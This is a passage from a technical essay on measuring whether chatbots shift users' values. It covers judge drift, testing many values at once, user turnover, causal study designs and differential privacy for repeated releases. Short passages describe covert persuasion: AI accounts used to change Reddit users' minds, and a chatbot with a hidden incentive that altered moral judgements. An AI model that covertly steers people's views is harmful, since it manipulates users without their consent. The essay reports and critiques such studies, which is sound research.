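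When a provider has to replace its judge, it can have both the old and new versions score a fixed reference set of conversations. Any systematic difference must come from the judge, because the conversations haven't changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a continuous version of this check for monitoring the quality of AI products, in which the current judge keeps re-scoring a fixed set of examples labelled by people. When Li switched the judge from one Gemini model to another, the system attributed the change to the judge rather than the product in all 60 runs.

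That switch moved scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a values monitor would have to rule out much smaller changes. Suppose a new judge changes 2% of the answers from no to yes and 1.5% from yes to no, a net rise of half a percentage point. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take a reference set of about 11,000 conversations. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 model calls, which could catch a failure like Mistral's but not a difference this small.

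The reference set must also resemble real traffic. The new version of Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's reference set, which included specially chosen clean and flawed proposals. On a broader set, the gap was 0.11 and could have been due to chance. A correction based on the reference set alone would have been too large.

The judge's error rates can change even if the judge stays the same, because they also depend on what people write. If more users start writing fiction about ruthless executives, for example, the judge may produce more false positives for achievement. A fixed reference set can't reveal this, since it contains none of the new stories. Pinterest handles the problem by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. If a chatbot provider doesn't let its staff read users' conversations without permission, they can check only the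 ones users have agreed to share, which may not be typical. This error seems to me the hardest to rule out without giving up some privacy.

### Testing many values at once

A monitor that covers all nineteen of Schwartz's narrower values would run nineteen tests. If no value had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

$$1-0.95^{19}\approx 62\%$$

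Splitting the results by twelve topics would make 228 tests, and about eleven of them would report a change by chance.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each value is about 0.26%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it nearly doubles the sample needed to detect a half-point rise, to about 190,000 relevant conversations a month. Rahman and colleagues used Holm's method, which applies that strict threshold to the strongest result and slightly looser ones to the rest. Zhang and Yang instead limited the expected share of false alarms among the changes they reported. Gemma's apparent strictness was significant at the ordinary 5% threshold but not after this correction.

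Values are also not independent of each other. In a ranking, one value can fall just because another has risen, so an analyst could easily report one shift as two. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's concern for others fell relative to their other values, but their direct ratings of it barely changed.

Repeating a test every month creates more chances for a false alarm. A common industry check tests for a change at the 5% level after every new observation. When Li ran it on data where nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs. Li's alternative is a running score of the evidence, designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the analyst checks it.

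A provider can avoid much of this by fixing its main hypothesis in advance. It could publish a plan to test whether personal focus rises in the six months after a new model comes out, since that is the direction Rahman and colleagues found. The plan would also specify the judge, the wording of the question, the rule for which conversations are relevant and the smallest rise that matters. One test in one direction needs about 80,000 relevant conversations a month, less than half the number needed for nineteen corrected tests. The provider could still look at the other values, but would treat any change in them as a lead to test on new data. Even a rise that passes the planned test might come from new users rather than a change in existing ones.

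## New users, changed users and other causes of a trend

The share of a chatbot's users who put a given value first can rise without any user changing, because the composition of the user base can change. Suppose that 20% of established users put achievement first, compared with 25% of new users, meaning anyone who joined after the chatbot's first two years. When new users are 10% of the total, the overall share is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 25%, or 20.5%. If new users grow to 20% of the total and the share within each group stays the same, the overall share rises by half a point to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 25%, or 21.0%.

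### Splitting a change into its parts

If a provider can link each user's records over time, an analyst can separate the people who stayed from those who left and those who joined. The change in the average is then the sum of three parts:

$$A_2-A_1=\underbrace{(S_2-S_1)}_{\text{people who stayed}}+\underbrace{a\,(N-S_2)}_{\text{arrivals}}-\underbrace{d\,(L-S_1)}_{\text{departures}}$$

*A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the averages for all users at the start and end, and *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> are the same averages for the people who stayed. *N* is the newcomers' average at the end, and *L* is the leavers' average at the start. Newcomers are a fraction *a* of the final users, and leavers are a fraction *d* of the original users.

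The table applies this to a chatbot with a million users, 200,000 of whom leave during the year and are replaced by new users. The percentages are the shares of users who put achievement first.

| What happened | People who stayed | People who left | Newcomers | Average for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users changed | 20.0% → 20.5% | 20.0% | 20.5% | 20.0% → 20.5% |
| Different people joined | 20.0% → 20.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% → 20.5% |
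| Different people left | 20.5% → 20.5% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 20.0% → 20.5% |
| Two changes cancelled out | 20.0% → 18.0% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% → 20.0% |

The first three rows look the same in a monthly report, but of those three, people changed only in the first. In the last row, the share fell by two points among 800,000 people, but the report doesn't show the fall because newcomers completely offset it.

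A provider that doesn't link records could still compare users by when they signed up. This would reveal a trend caused by new users joining, but not one caused by existing users leaving. In the third row, the average for everyone who signed up before the year began rises from 20.0% to 20.5%, just as it would if they had changed their minds.

Opposite changes among the people who stay can also cancel out, leaving *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> equal. A panel could count the people who switched, but the judge model's mistakes would make many others appear to switch. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, as in the previous section, and makes its mistakes independently each month, about 11% of people whose values hadn't changed would appear to switch between two months. The analyst could estimate this false switching from two readings a week apart, since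 few people's values should change in a week, and subtract it from the switching measured over a year.

### New habits or new people at Copilot

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared the two kinds of change among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day to measure trends across all users. They also collected every conversation from 11,905 people, chosen so that light and heavy users were both well represented. To focus on those who had recently started, they excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months.

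Over the six months, the share of Copilot conversations in which users looked up a simple fact fell from 62% to 49%, while the share in which they asked for a piece of text rose from 6% to 12%. Users' sentences also became much longer. These changes may mean that people were learning to use Copilot for harder tasks.

To check this, the researchers divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Individuals had changed little. For example, their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, judging by sentence length. Overall, changes in the population were about three times as large as changes within users. The two sometimes went in opposite directions. Messages per conversation rose across the population but fell among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days.

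Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the difference to newcomers. Their evidence comes from people who used Copilot on only one to four days and so had little time to develop new habits. Among them, those who arrived later in the study already behaved differently from those who arrived earlier, in line with the overall trend.

The study measured tasks and writing style, and users' values may be more or less stable. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for changes users had in common, so they could have missed people changing in opposite directions. They repeated the analysis on WildChat, where they could link a person's conversations only roughly. Changes within users were again usually smaller than changes in the population, but some trends differed from those on Copilot. For example, requests to gather information for a larger task became more common on Copilot and less common in WildChat.

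If values followed the Copilot pattern, only about 0.17 points of a half-point rise would come from people changing their values. Detecting a change that small with separate monthly samples would require about 900,000 relevant conversations a month, nine times as many as detecting the full half-point rise.

### Why the same people may write differently

Even when the same people change what they write, outside events or a new feature may be the cause, rather than what the chatbot told them. A new model can also change what people write without changing what they care about. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture using an image generator, and randomly assigned them to an older or a newer model without telling them which. People with the newer model got closer to the picture, and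 about half of the improvement came from their different prompts. They adapted their prompts within a session of at most 25 minutes.

A chatbot's manner can also affect how people use it. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. For 18 days, half the users had a warm, empathetic version and half had a concise, neutral one. The versions used the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. Users of the warm version exchanged 24% more rounds of messages. After their first session, they also started 49% more sessions with social conversation, a category that includes emotional expression, companionship and role-play.

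A warmer chatbot could mislead a values monitor by making more users willing to discuss a topic. Suppose that 500 of a neutral chatbot's 10,000 users discuss a conflict between work and family, and 100 of them, or 20%, put achievement first. With a warmer version, the same 500 users discuss it, as do another 250 who would otherwise have kept it to themselves. If 35 of those 250 put achievement first, the share falls to 135 out of 750, or 18%. The chatbot appears to have made users less ambitious, but it has only made more of them willing to talk. An analyst should therefore track how many users discuss such conflicts as well as what they say.

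News of a model release can affect a trend separately from the new model itself. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) measured how the content of Reddit posts about chatbots changed around six model releases. If people raise the same subjects with the chatbot, its logs will change too.

### Ways to isolate the chatbot's influence

To separate a chatbot's influence from these other causes, a researcher has to estimate what users would have written without that influence. The designs in the table use different comparisons to make this estimate.

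| Design | Comparison | Main weakness | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at a release | Users just before and just after a new model | Other things may change at the same time | Anyone with dated conversations |
| Staggered release | Countries that get the model early or late | An event may affect only one country | The provider sets the dates, but outsiders can use public data |
| Random assignment | Users who get different versions by chance | It misses any influence the versions share | The provider, or outsiders with recruited volunteers |
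| Group kept on an old model | Users with and without the updates | People may leave or use another chatbot | The provider |
| Survey of non-users | People who do and don't use chatbots | The groups differ in other ways | Anyone who can run a survey |

### Looking for a change at each release

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used the first of these designs to test whether chatbots narrow the range of their users' ideas. The paper proposes a feedback loop in which a model learns people's beliefs from their writing and repeats them to users, who become more confident in them. Later models learn from what those users write. If this is happening, each update that includes new human data should speed up the loss of diversity in users' ideas.

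The researchers used 837,989 WildChat conversations from about a year. Language models listed the concepts in each conversation, and software arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the ends of the branches. The main analysis covered the roughly 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. It measured the diversity of users' concepts as

$$D=1-\frac{\log \mathrm{E}\left[\,|T|\,/\,|T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

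Here |*T*| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and |*T<sub>uv</sub>*| is the number in the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, *u* and *v*. E is the average over such pairs. *D* is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts where every pair shares a branch of 1,000, *D* is 0.5.

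Qiu and colleagues then looked at three dates when the WildChat site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They fitted one curve to the diversity scores before each switch and another to those after it, and tested whether the slope changed abruptly. This method, called a regression kink design, assumes that the mix of users, the seasons and most other influences change gradually, so they shouldn't cause a sudden bend. The site usually switched some time after OpenAI released the version, which should have reduced the effect of launch publicity.

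The diversity of value-related concepts turned downward at all three switches on the main measure. The result for the third switch was fragile, since only one of the five alternative measures showed a statistically significant fall. Over the whole period, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

New users could have caused the bends in the trend, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for who they were, the date, their language and other factors. After more updates, these users' concepts were less diverse on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, which had data from 181 users, *p* was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. This is weak evidence that individuals had changed.

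A more basic problem for influence monitoring is that diversity doesn't show which way users' values have moved. Users could all come to value achievement more and remain just as varied, or become more alike without any change in their average values. People can also mention a concept without endorsing it, so someone who defends religious law and someone who attacks it may both add "religious law" to the tree.

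The researchers call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. Users may have adapted their requests to the new version, as people did with the image generators. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could get better evidence by randomising and by following users for longer. Outsiders might use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for volunteers.

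### Staggering a release

If a model reaches some countries before others, the later countries show what might have happened without it. Suppose the share of users who put achievement first rises from 20.0% to 20.9% in a country with the new model, and from 19.0% to 19.4% in a country that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the countries to start at different levels but assumes that, without the new model, both would have changed by the same amount.

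*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Change.org, which launched an AI writing tool in the US, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before it did in Australia. Access to the tool made the typical petition about 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions 23% more similar to one another. The tool didn't help petitions attract more signatures or comments.

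The researchers had good reasons to trust the comparison: petitions in the four countries had followed similar trends before the launch, and the results held for people who wrote petitions both with and without access to the tool, so new writers can't explain them. But the researchers estimate that AI generated more than half of the petitions written with access during those weeks. The text changed partly because AI was writing it, so the change is weak evidence about people's opinions.

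A values monitor could repeat this with a new model, using only what users wrote. The weak point would be the small number of countries. If the early country held an election during those weeks, the analyst could easily mistake the campaign's effect for the model's.

### Assigning versions at random

Random assignment within each country avoids that problem, because an election affects both groups alike. If the same judge model reads both groups' conversations, a change of judge should also affect them about equally. The judge could still make more mistakes with one chatbot's style than the other's. Li and colleagues had people check a sample of their labels for users' opening requests, and found error rates of 16.3% for the warm version and 16.0% for the neutral one. Those rates were close enough for their purposes, but a gap of 0.3 points could matter when the effect is only half a point.

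The result applies to the version people were given, not necessarily to any particular thing it told them. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll trades insults with the chatbot. If the troll ends up more cynical about democracy than the therapist, the rudeness may not be the reason, since the troll helped to create it and may have been more cynical to begin with. A provider could therefore find that a new model moves users towards valuing achievement without learning which of the model's behaviours caused the change.

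Comparing two versions also misses any influence they share. All three chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues moved people towards personal focus, so a trial that only compared the three with each other would have missed most of that effect.

A provider could extend random assignment by keeping a small group of users on an old model for a year or more, so that slow effects have time to build up. In the Agnes experiment, the warm version increased sessions by 3% in the first six days and by 30% in the last six, so a test lasting less than a week would have missed most of the effect. However, people with an outdated model might leave or use a competitor's, and those who remained would no longer be a random group. The old model may also influence its users, so the comparison would measure only the difference the updates made.

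### Including people who don't use chatbots

To measure a chatbot's total influence, researchers need to survey people who don't use one, but people who choose to use a chatbot may already have different values from those who don't. It can also be hard to tell whether chatbot use changed before or after the outcome being studied. *Living with AI Companions* measured use and well-being at the same follow-up, so it couldn't show which had changed first. The paper repeated the analysis with simulated levels of use between the two surveys and still found a link with lower well-being, which makes the result less dependent on when use was measured.

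Users normally choose whether to talk to a chatbot, but outside researchers can recruit volunteers and assign them at random. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) randomly assigned consenting Reddit users either to talk to a chatbot about their toxic comments or to a control group that had no such conversation. It found no statistically significant difference in how the two groups then behaved on Reddit. Research on values could also look for effects outside the chatbot, where a change is more likely to be real than an adaptation to the model.

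Another option is to offer a chatbot to randomly chosen people and let them decide whether to use it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) did this with patients to estimate how using a chatbot affected their healthcare spending. The calculation divides the difference in outcomes between people who did and didn't get the offer by the difference in their rates of use:

$$\text{effect of use}=\frac{\text{difference in outcomes}}{\text{difference in rates of use}}$$

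If the offer raises the share of people who use the chatbot by 20 percentage points and the share who put achievement first by 0.1 points, the estimated effect on those who used the chatbot because of the offer is 0.1 / 0.20, or 0.5 points. This assumes that the offer affects people only by getting them to use the chatbot. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes 25 times as many people as detecting one of 0.5 points, so the survey has to be huge. People who would use a chatbot only if offered one are also becoming harder to find.

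### Experimenting on people's values

Only a provider can randomise versions across its ordinary users, or keep some of them on an old model without recruiting them for a study. These are the most informative tests of everyday influence. Mitchell and colleagues point out that volunteers who know researchers are recording their conversations may use a chatbot differently. Ordinary users behave naturally because they don't know they are being studied, but this also means they haven't agreed to an experiment on their values.

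People objected strongly to a University of Zurich study that experimented on Reddit users without their knowledge. The researchers used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments on a forum where people invite others to change their minds, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university initially stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

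*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also studied covert influence, but with more care. An ethics board approved the study, and participants consented to the procedures. The researchers avoided extreme topics and told participants afterwards about the chatbot's hidden incentive. Debriefing gives people a chance to reconsider, but it may not undo the effect. The changes in moral judgement that Teng and colleagues produced lasted at least two weeks.

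A provider can reasonably defend a randomised experiment on its users if it only compares versions it would have released anyway. It already changes the model for everyone, usually without measuring the effect on their values. Giving a random half of users the new version three months early exposes nobody to a model they wouldn't otherwise have had, and might reveal a harmful influence before it reaches the other half. This defence doesn't cover a version designed to shift people's values, which would need their informed consent. It also doesn't justify continuing a test once early results suggest harm, so the provider should decide in advance what result would make it stop.

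## Keeping a measurement private when it is repeated for years

A staggered release, or a group kept on an old model, is informative only if the provider keeps measuring for months or years. But differential privacy protects people less each time the provider publishes another count about them.

Suppose the provider in the invented example of a million users publishes the number of yes answers every month for ten years, with ε = 1 each time. The noise in each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, which is enough to hide Joanne's answer. But values change slowly, so if Joanne puts achievement first in January, she will probably do so in most later months. The noise is fresh each month, so it averages out, and over 120 months the average noise has a standard deviation of only 0.13 people. Someone who knew everyone else's answers could subtract them from the published figures,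 average what remained, and easily tell whether Joanne usually got a yes.

The formal guarantee also weakens, because the budgets add up to a total ε of 120. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017) write in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* that *T* independent collections, each with budget ε, can make a sequence of results up to *e*<sup>*T*ε</sup> times as likely for one user history as for another. Here that factor is *e*<sup>120</sup>, or about 10<sup>52</sup>.

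Whether record-level privacy is enough depends on how often people come back. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, consider it enough for a website where people check whether they have flu symptoms, since most visit once, but not for a search engine, which people use repeatedly. People tend to use chatbots repeatedly too, so record-level privacy is probably not enough for them either.

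A record-level guarantee can therefore look better than it is. If a provider ran Urania, the system by Liu and colleagues, on only the new conversations each month, each conversation would appear in one run, and its guarantee would be the same after ten years. But Joanne's protection as a person would weaken every month. If the provider instead reclustered the whole history each month, every run would also use more of each old conversation's privacy budget.

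A user-level guarantee has to cover every month a person takes part. Someone who leaves after two years uses only 24 months of budget, but the provider can't know in advance who will leave, so it has to plan for people who stay the full ten years.

### What 120 monthly releases cost

Suppose the provider allows a total of ε = 1 per person and splits it evenly, so each monthly release gets 1/120. With *k* releases and *n* users, the standard deviation of the noise in each published share is

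$$\text{SD}_{\text{provider}}=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,k}{\varepsilon\,n}$$

For 120 releases, that is about 170 people, or 0.017 percentage points of a million users. The sampling error is larger, at 0.04 points, but the rise from 20.0% to 20.5% would still be easy to detect. But in a group of 500 users, 170 people is 34 percentage points. Even if an analyst fitted a straight line through all 120 months, the estimated change over ten years would have a standard deviation of about 11 points.

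A million users is also a generous assumption, since many people write nothing relevant in a given month. If only 100,000 users wrote something relevant, the noise would be about 0.17 points, compared with a sampling error of 0.13.

These figures assume that users trust the provider to collect the true answers and add the noise. In the local model, each user's device adds the noise before sending anything. The usual method is **randomised response**, which survey researchers developed in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. The device sends the true answer with probability

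$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, *p* is 73%. If 20% of users have a true yes, about 36% of devices send one, and the provider corrects for this:

$$\text{estimated share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

Nobody can be sure about any one device, but the errors mostly cancel over a million of them. With a total budget of ε over *k* releases, the noise in each share has a standard deviation of

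$$\text{SD}_{\text{device}}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2k}}{\left(e^{\varepsilon/k}-1\right)\sqrt{n}}$$

For one release at ε = 1, this is about 0.1 points. If that ε is split evenly across 120 releases, it is 12 points for each release, because each device reports its true value only 50.2% of the time. A true rise of half a point would then change the observed share by about 0.002 points.

| Who adds the noise | Releases sharing ε = 1 | Noise for a million users | Noise for a group of 500 |
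|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1 | 0.0001 points | 0.3 points |
| Provider | 120 | 0.017 points | 34 points |
| Each device | 1 | 0.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Each device | 120 | 12 points | More than 500 points |

The simplest remedy is to publish less often. If the provider counted one answer per user each year and published ten figures instead of 120, the noise for the group of 500 would fall from 34 points to 2.8, not much more than the group's sampling error of 1.8 points. The provider could then detect a ten-point change in a group this small, but still not a half-point change.

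Monitoring each person for only one year in ten doesn't help. Each month's privacy budget would be ten times as large, but the provider would measure a tenth as many people, so the noise in the share would stay the same and the sampling error would grow.

A more careful calculation of the total budget does help. If each release has a budget of ε, the "advanced composition" rule in Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues' *Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) gives

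$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}+k\,\varepsilon\left(e^{\varepsilon}-1\right)$$

When ε is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. If δ is one in a billion, each month's budget can be about 1/72 instead of 1/120. That lowers the noise for the group of 500 from 34 points to 20, and the noise from a million devices from 12 points to 7.

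The rule works only if the provider accepts a δ above zero. *Securing Dynamic Data* (Henzinger and Safavi) interprets δ as a small probability that the protection fails. The provider should keep δ far below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of users, because a mechanism that publishes one random person's raw data satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*. Harrison and Leeman (2026) describe this "catastrophe mechanism" in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*.

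### The tree method

In 2010, two groups independently found a better way to publish a running total: Dwork and colleagues, and Chan, Shi and Song in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*. The total could be the number of users who have switched to putting achievement first since monitoring began. If the monitor counts only a person's first switch, each person can add at most one to the total.

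Henzinger and Safavi start with two simpler methods. In the first, the provider adds fresh noise to every running total. Over eight months, a switch in month 1 raises all eight totals, so the noise in each has to be eight times as large as for a single count. In the second, the provider adds noise to each month's count of new switches and sums the results. Each switch then affects only one noisy count, but the total for month 8 includes the noise from all eight months.

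The tree method adds noise to blocks of months:

| Length of block | Months in each block |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1; 2; 3; 4; 5; 6; 7; 8 |
| 2 months | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 |
| 4 months | 1–4; 5–8 |
| 8 months | 1–8 |

If Joanne switches in month 3, she is counted in four blocks: month 3, months 3–4, months 1–4 and months 1–8. Each block therefore needs four times as much noise as a single count would. To publish the total for month 7, the provider adds the noisy counts for months 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the total contains only three amounts of noise. For month 8, it needs only the block for months 1–8. Doubling the length of the series adds only one level of blocks.

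The next table compares the noise in each of the three methods' least accurate total when ε = 1 for the whole series. The noise is given as a standard deviation, measured in number of people.

| Method | 8 months | 120 months | 3,650 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 11 | 170 | 5,200 |
| Noise on each period, then sum | 4 | 15 | 85 |
| Tree | 10 | 24 | 56 |

For monthly figures over ten years, the tree is less accurate than adding noise to each month's figure and summing the results. It becomes more accurate only for much longer series, such as daily figures over the same ten years.

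In 2010, Dwork and colleagues proved that the error of any such counter must grow at least in proportion to log *T*, where *T* is the number of periods. The tree's error grows faster, and for sixteen years nobody knew whether a better method existed. In 2026, Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, and Harrison and Leeman proved that none does, apart from constant factors. With δ = 0, the expected worst error over the series must grow as

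$$\frac{(\log T)^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If δ is a small fixed number, the power falls from 2 to 3/2. Harrison and Leeman show that it stays at 2 for the very small values of δ that providers should use. Both proofs also apply when the program has the whole series in advance, so a provider can't avoid the limit by waiting ten years and publishing every total at once. But constant factors matter a lot over 120 months, so the simpler method can still do better in the table.

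### Counting changes instead of people

Joanne can get a yes for putting achievement first every month, so the monthly share of users with a yes is not a running total of one-time events. But the provider can turn it into a running total by recording +1 when a user's answer becomes yes and −1 when it stops being yes. The privacy loss then depends on how often users' answers change instead of how long users stay.

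Suppose each user can have at most two recorded changes in ten years, including their first yes. If the provider adds noise to each month's changes and sums the noisy results, the noise after 120 months has a standard deviation of about 31 people, compared with 170 if it makes a fresh count every month. For the group of 500, that reduces the noise from 34 percentage points to about 6.

The judge model's mistakes would probably cancel out this gain. At the error rates used earlier, 11% of people falsely appear to switch from one month to the next, which adds up to about 13 false changes per person over ten years. If the provider allowed for 13 changes per person, the noise would be about 200 people, more than it started with. If it ignored everything after the second change, most users' records would soon be wrong. The provider could combine several months of answers before recording a change,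 but it would detect real changes later.

Erlingsson and colleagues designed a version for devices that add their own noise. If each person's answer changes at most *k* times over *d* periods, the error in the count is at most about

$$\frac{(\ln d)^2\,k\sqrt{n}}{\varepsilon}$$

ignoring a constant factor. For a million users, 120 months and two changes, this is about 46,000 people, or 4.6 percentage points. That is better than 12 points but still far too much to detect a half-point rise.

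### Devices that remember their answers

A device can also avoid giving away more each month by repeating the same noisy answer. Google used this approach in the first large deployment of local differential privacy. *RAPPOR* (2014), which introduced the system, points out that ordinary randomised response gives no lasting protection when the same person answers repeatedly. A RAPPOR device therefore randomises its answer once and stores the result. According to *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015), it uses the stored answer for every report of the same value. It also adds more noise to each report, because someone could otherwise track the device by its stored answer.

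If Joanne's answer never changed, the stored noise would protect it as well after 120 months as after one. The provider could use the full ε = 1 for the stored answer, keeping that part of the noise at about 0.1 points for a million users. Most of this error would also cancel when an analyst compared two months, because most devices would repeat the same stored answers.

Microsoft had a harder problem because it wanted to collect numbers that change constantly, such as how many seconds a person used an app each day. A device would therefore keep moving to new stored answers. Ding and colleagues had each device randomly round its number to one of a few values, in a way that keeps the average correct. Small changes then usually leave the rounded value the same. Microsoft deployed the system on millions of devices, starting with test users of Windows 10. A monitor could use similar rounding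 if the judge model gave scores from 0 to 100, but not if it gave only a yes or no.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that remembering answers violates differential privacy, because the company can distinguish a user whose value keeps changing from one whose value stays the same. They consider the leak limited, since a new response reveals that something changed but not what it was before or after. They also add some noise to hide when a large change happens. This seems reasonable for app usage, but the date of a change in someone's values could be revealing by itself, for example if it came a month after a bereavement or a religious conversion.

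In *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data*, Joseph, Ullman and colleagues (2018) make the stronger objection that Microsoft's guarantee depends on how other people behave, so it may not protect someone with unusual habits.

### Spending the budget only when something changes

If the share stays close to 20% for two years, publishing a new estimate every month wastes most of the privacy budget. Dwork and colleagues describe a method in which the provider repeats its last published figure until a noisy comparison suggests that the true figure has moved past a threshold. The provider sets a maximum number of updates in advance, and the program stops if more are needed.

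That method relies on a trusted provider that holds everyone's data. Joseph and colleagues achieve something similar when devices add their own noise, by letting users vote on whether the published figure is out of date:

1. At the end of each period, a device compares the average of its own recent data with its average at the last update.
2. It sends a noisy vote on whether a new estimate is needed. Devices that have seen a large change vote in every period, and those with smaller changes vote less often.
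3. If enough votes are yes, every device sends a noisy version of its recent average, and the provider publishes a new estimate. Otherwise the old one stands.

Each device can base only a limited number of votes and estimates on its real data, and after that it sends random ones. The privacy guarantee therefore holds whatever the data are like. Accuracy depends on three assumptions: users belong to groups whose members' data follow the same pattern, these patterns rarely change, and each user produces a fair amount of data in each period.

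Influence monitoring fits these assumptions badly. In the simplest case, with one large group, reaching an error of α takes roughly 1/α² observations per user in each period, and the method can handle changes in fewer than about εα√*n* periods. For an error of half a percentage point with a million users and ε = 1, that means 40,000 observations per user and changes in fewer than five periods. Few people reveal their values to a chatbot even 40 times a month. If the rise is steady, at about 400 users a month, the pattern changes every month and the method reaches its limit within half a year. The method is much better suited to a sudden jump after a new model comes out, as long as the jump is large.

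### Hiding each report among the others

Local noise has to be large because the provider knows which device sent each report. Erlingsson and colleagues showed that much less noise is enough if an intermediary removes identifying details and shuffles the reports before anyone analyses them. For yes/no answers, if each device uses a budget of ε₀ of at most 1, the guarantee against someone who sees only the shuffled reports is, ignoring a constant factor,

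$$\varepsilon_{\text{shuffled}}\approx\varepsilon_0\,e^{\varepsilon_0/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With a million users, ε₀ = 1 and δ of one in a billion, this is about 0.0075 a month, or 0.9 over 120 months. Devices could then add noise of 0.1 points instead of 12 to each monthly report and keep the ten-year total near 1. The missing constant could easily make the total several times larger, but the improvement would still be large.

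Smaller groups benefit much less. If each report names a group of 500 users, it is hidden only among that group's reports, and the same formula gives 0.34 a month, or about 40 over ten years. Fake accounts also weaken the protection, because an attacker who controls them can recognise their reports and ignore them.

The intermediary also has to prevent anyone from linking a user's reports from one month to the next. Shuffling therefore suits repeated cross-sections but not panels, which need those links.

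### Budgets that start again

Many deployments avoid the problem by setting a budget that resets every day, week or month. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) examined the software on Mac computers to find out how much privacy loss Apple allowed. Each item a computer sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is fairly strict. But a computer could send several items a day, for a daily total of up to 16 across the four types of data that Apple had first announced. Because the budget reset every day, the possible total grew by 16 for each day since the user had opted in, reaching 480 after 30 days.

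Apple said that it attached no identifiers to the data, which it periodically deleted from its server. Joseph and colleagues accept that such steps may give strong protection in practice, because they make it difficult to combine one person's reports, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee this protection.

Google's keyboard study had a much smaller budget of ln(3) per device per week. If a similar study ran continuously for ten years, the total could still reach about 570. Cheu and colleagues describe a ledger for the system Google uses in Recorder. The ledger is protected by secure hardware and can record a rule such as "all data before 2025-01-01 has no remaining budget". This can stop an analyst from using old data again, but new uploads come with new budgets. Google also plans to let devices change their identifiers, and the system then couldn't add up how much budget one person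 had used over the years.

Resetting the privacy budget each month makes a monitor far more accurate. With ε = 1 a month, the noise for a group of 500 falls from 34 points to 0.3. The guarantee still limits what anyone can learn from a single month's figure, so it protects something that was true of Joanne for only one month, such as an interest in moving to Bristol. It gives much weaker protection to anything that stays true for years, and people's values are among their most stable traits.

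Researchers have also studied a compromise called privacy expiration, in which the guarantee for each piece of data weakens gradually as the data age. It might suit data about passing moods better than data about lasting commitments, since a description of Joanne's religious values from eight years ago could still be accurate.

Tang and colleagues urged Apple to disclose its privacy settings, give users a choice and limit the total privacy loss over a device's lifetime as well as each day. The most useful number for a values monitor to disclose would be the total ε for someone who stays for the whole study.

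## Following the same users under pseudonyms

When a monitoring study follows a panel of users for years, analysts can compare each person's new measurements with their earlier ones, using each person as their own baseline. Joanne may always have cared more about her career than most people do, but that doesn't affect a comparison of what she wrote this year with what she wrote last year.

### How many people a panel needs

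When a provider compares two separate samples, one may happen to contain more ambitious people than the other. A panel avoids most of this error as long as people's answers are fairly stable. To detect a change from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> at the 5% level with 80% power, as before, it needs

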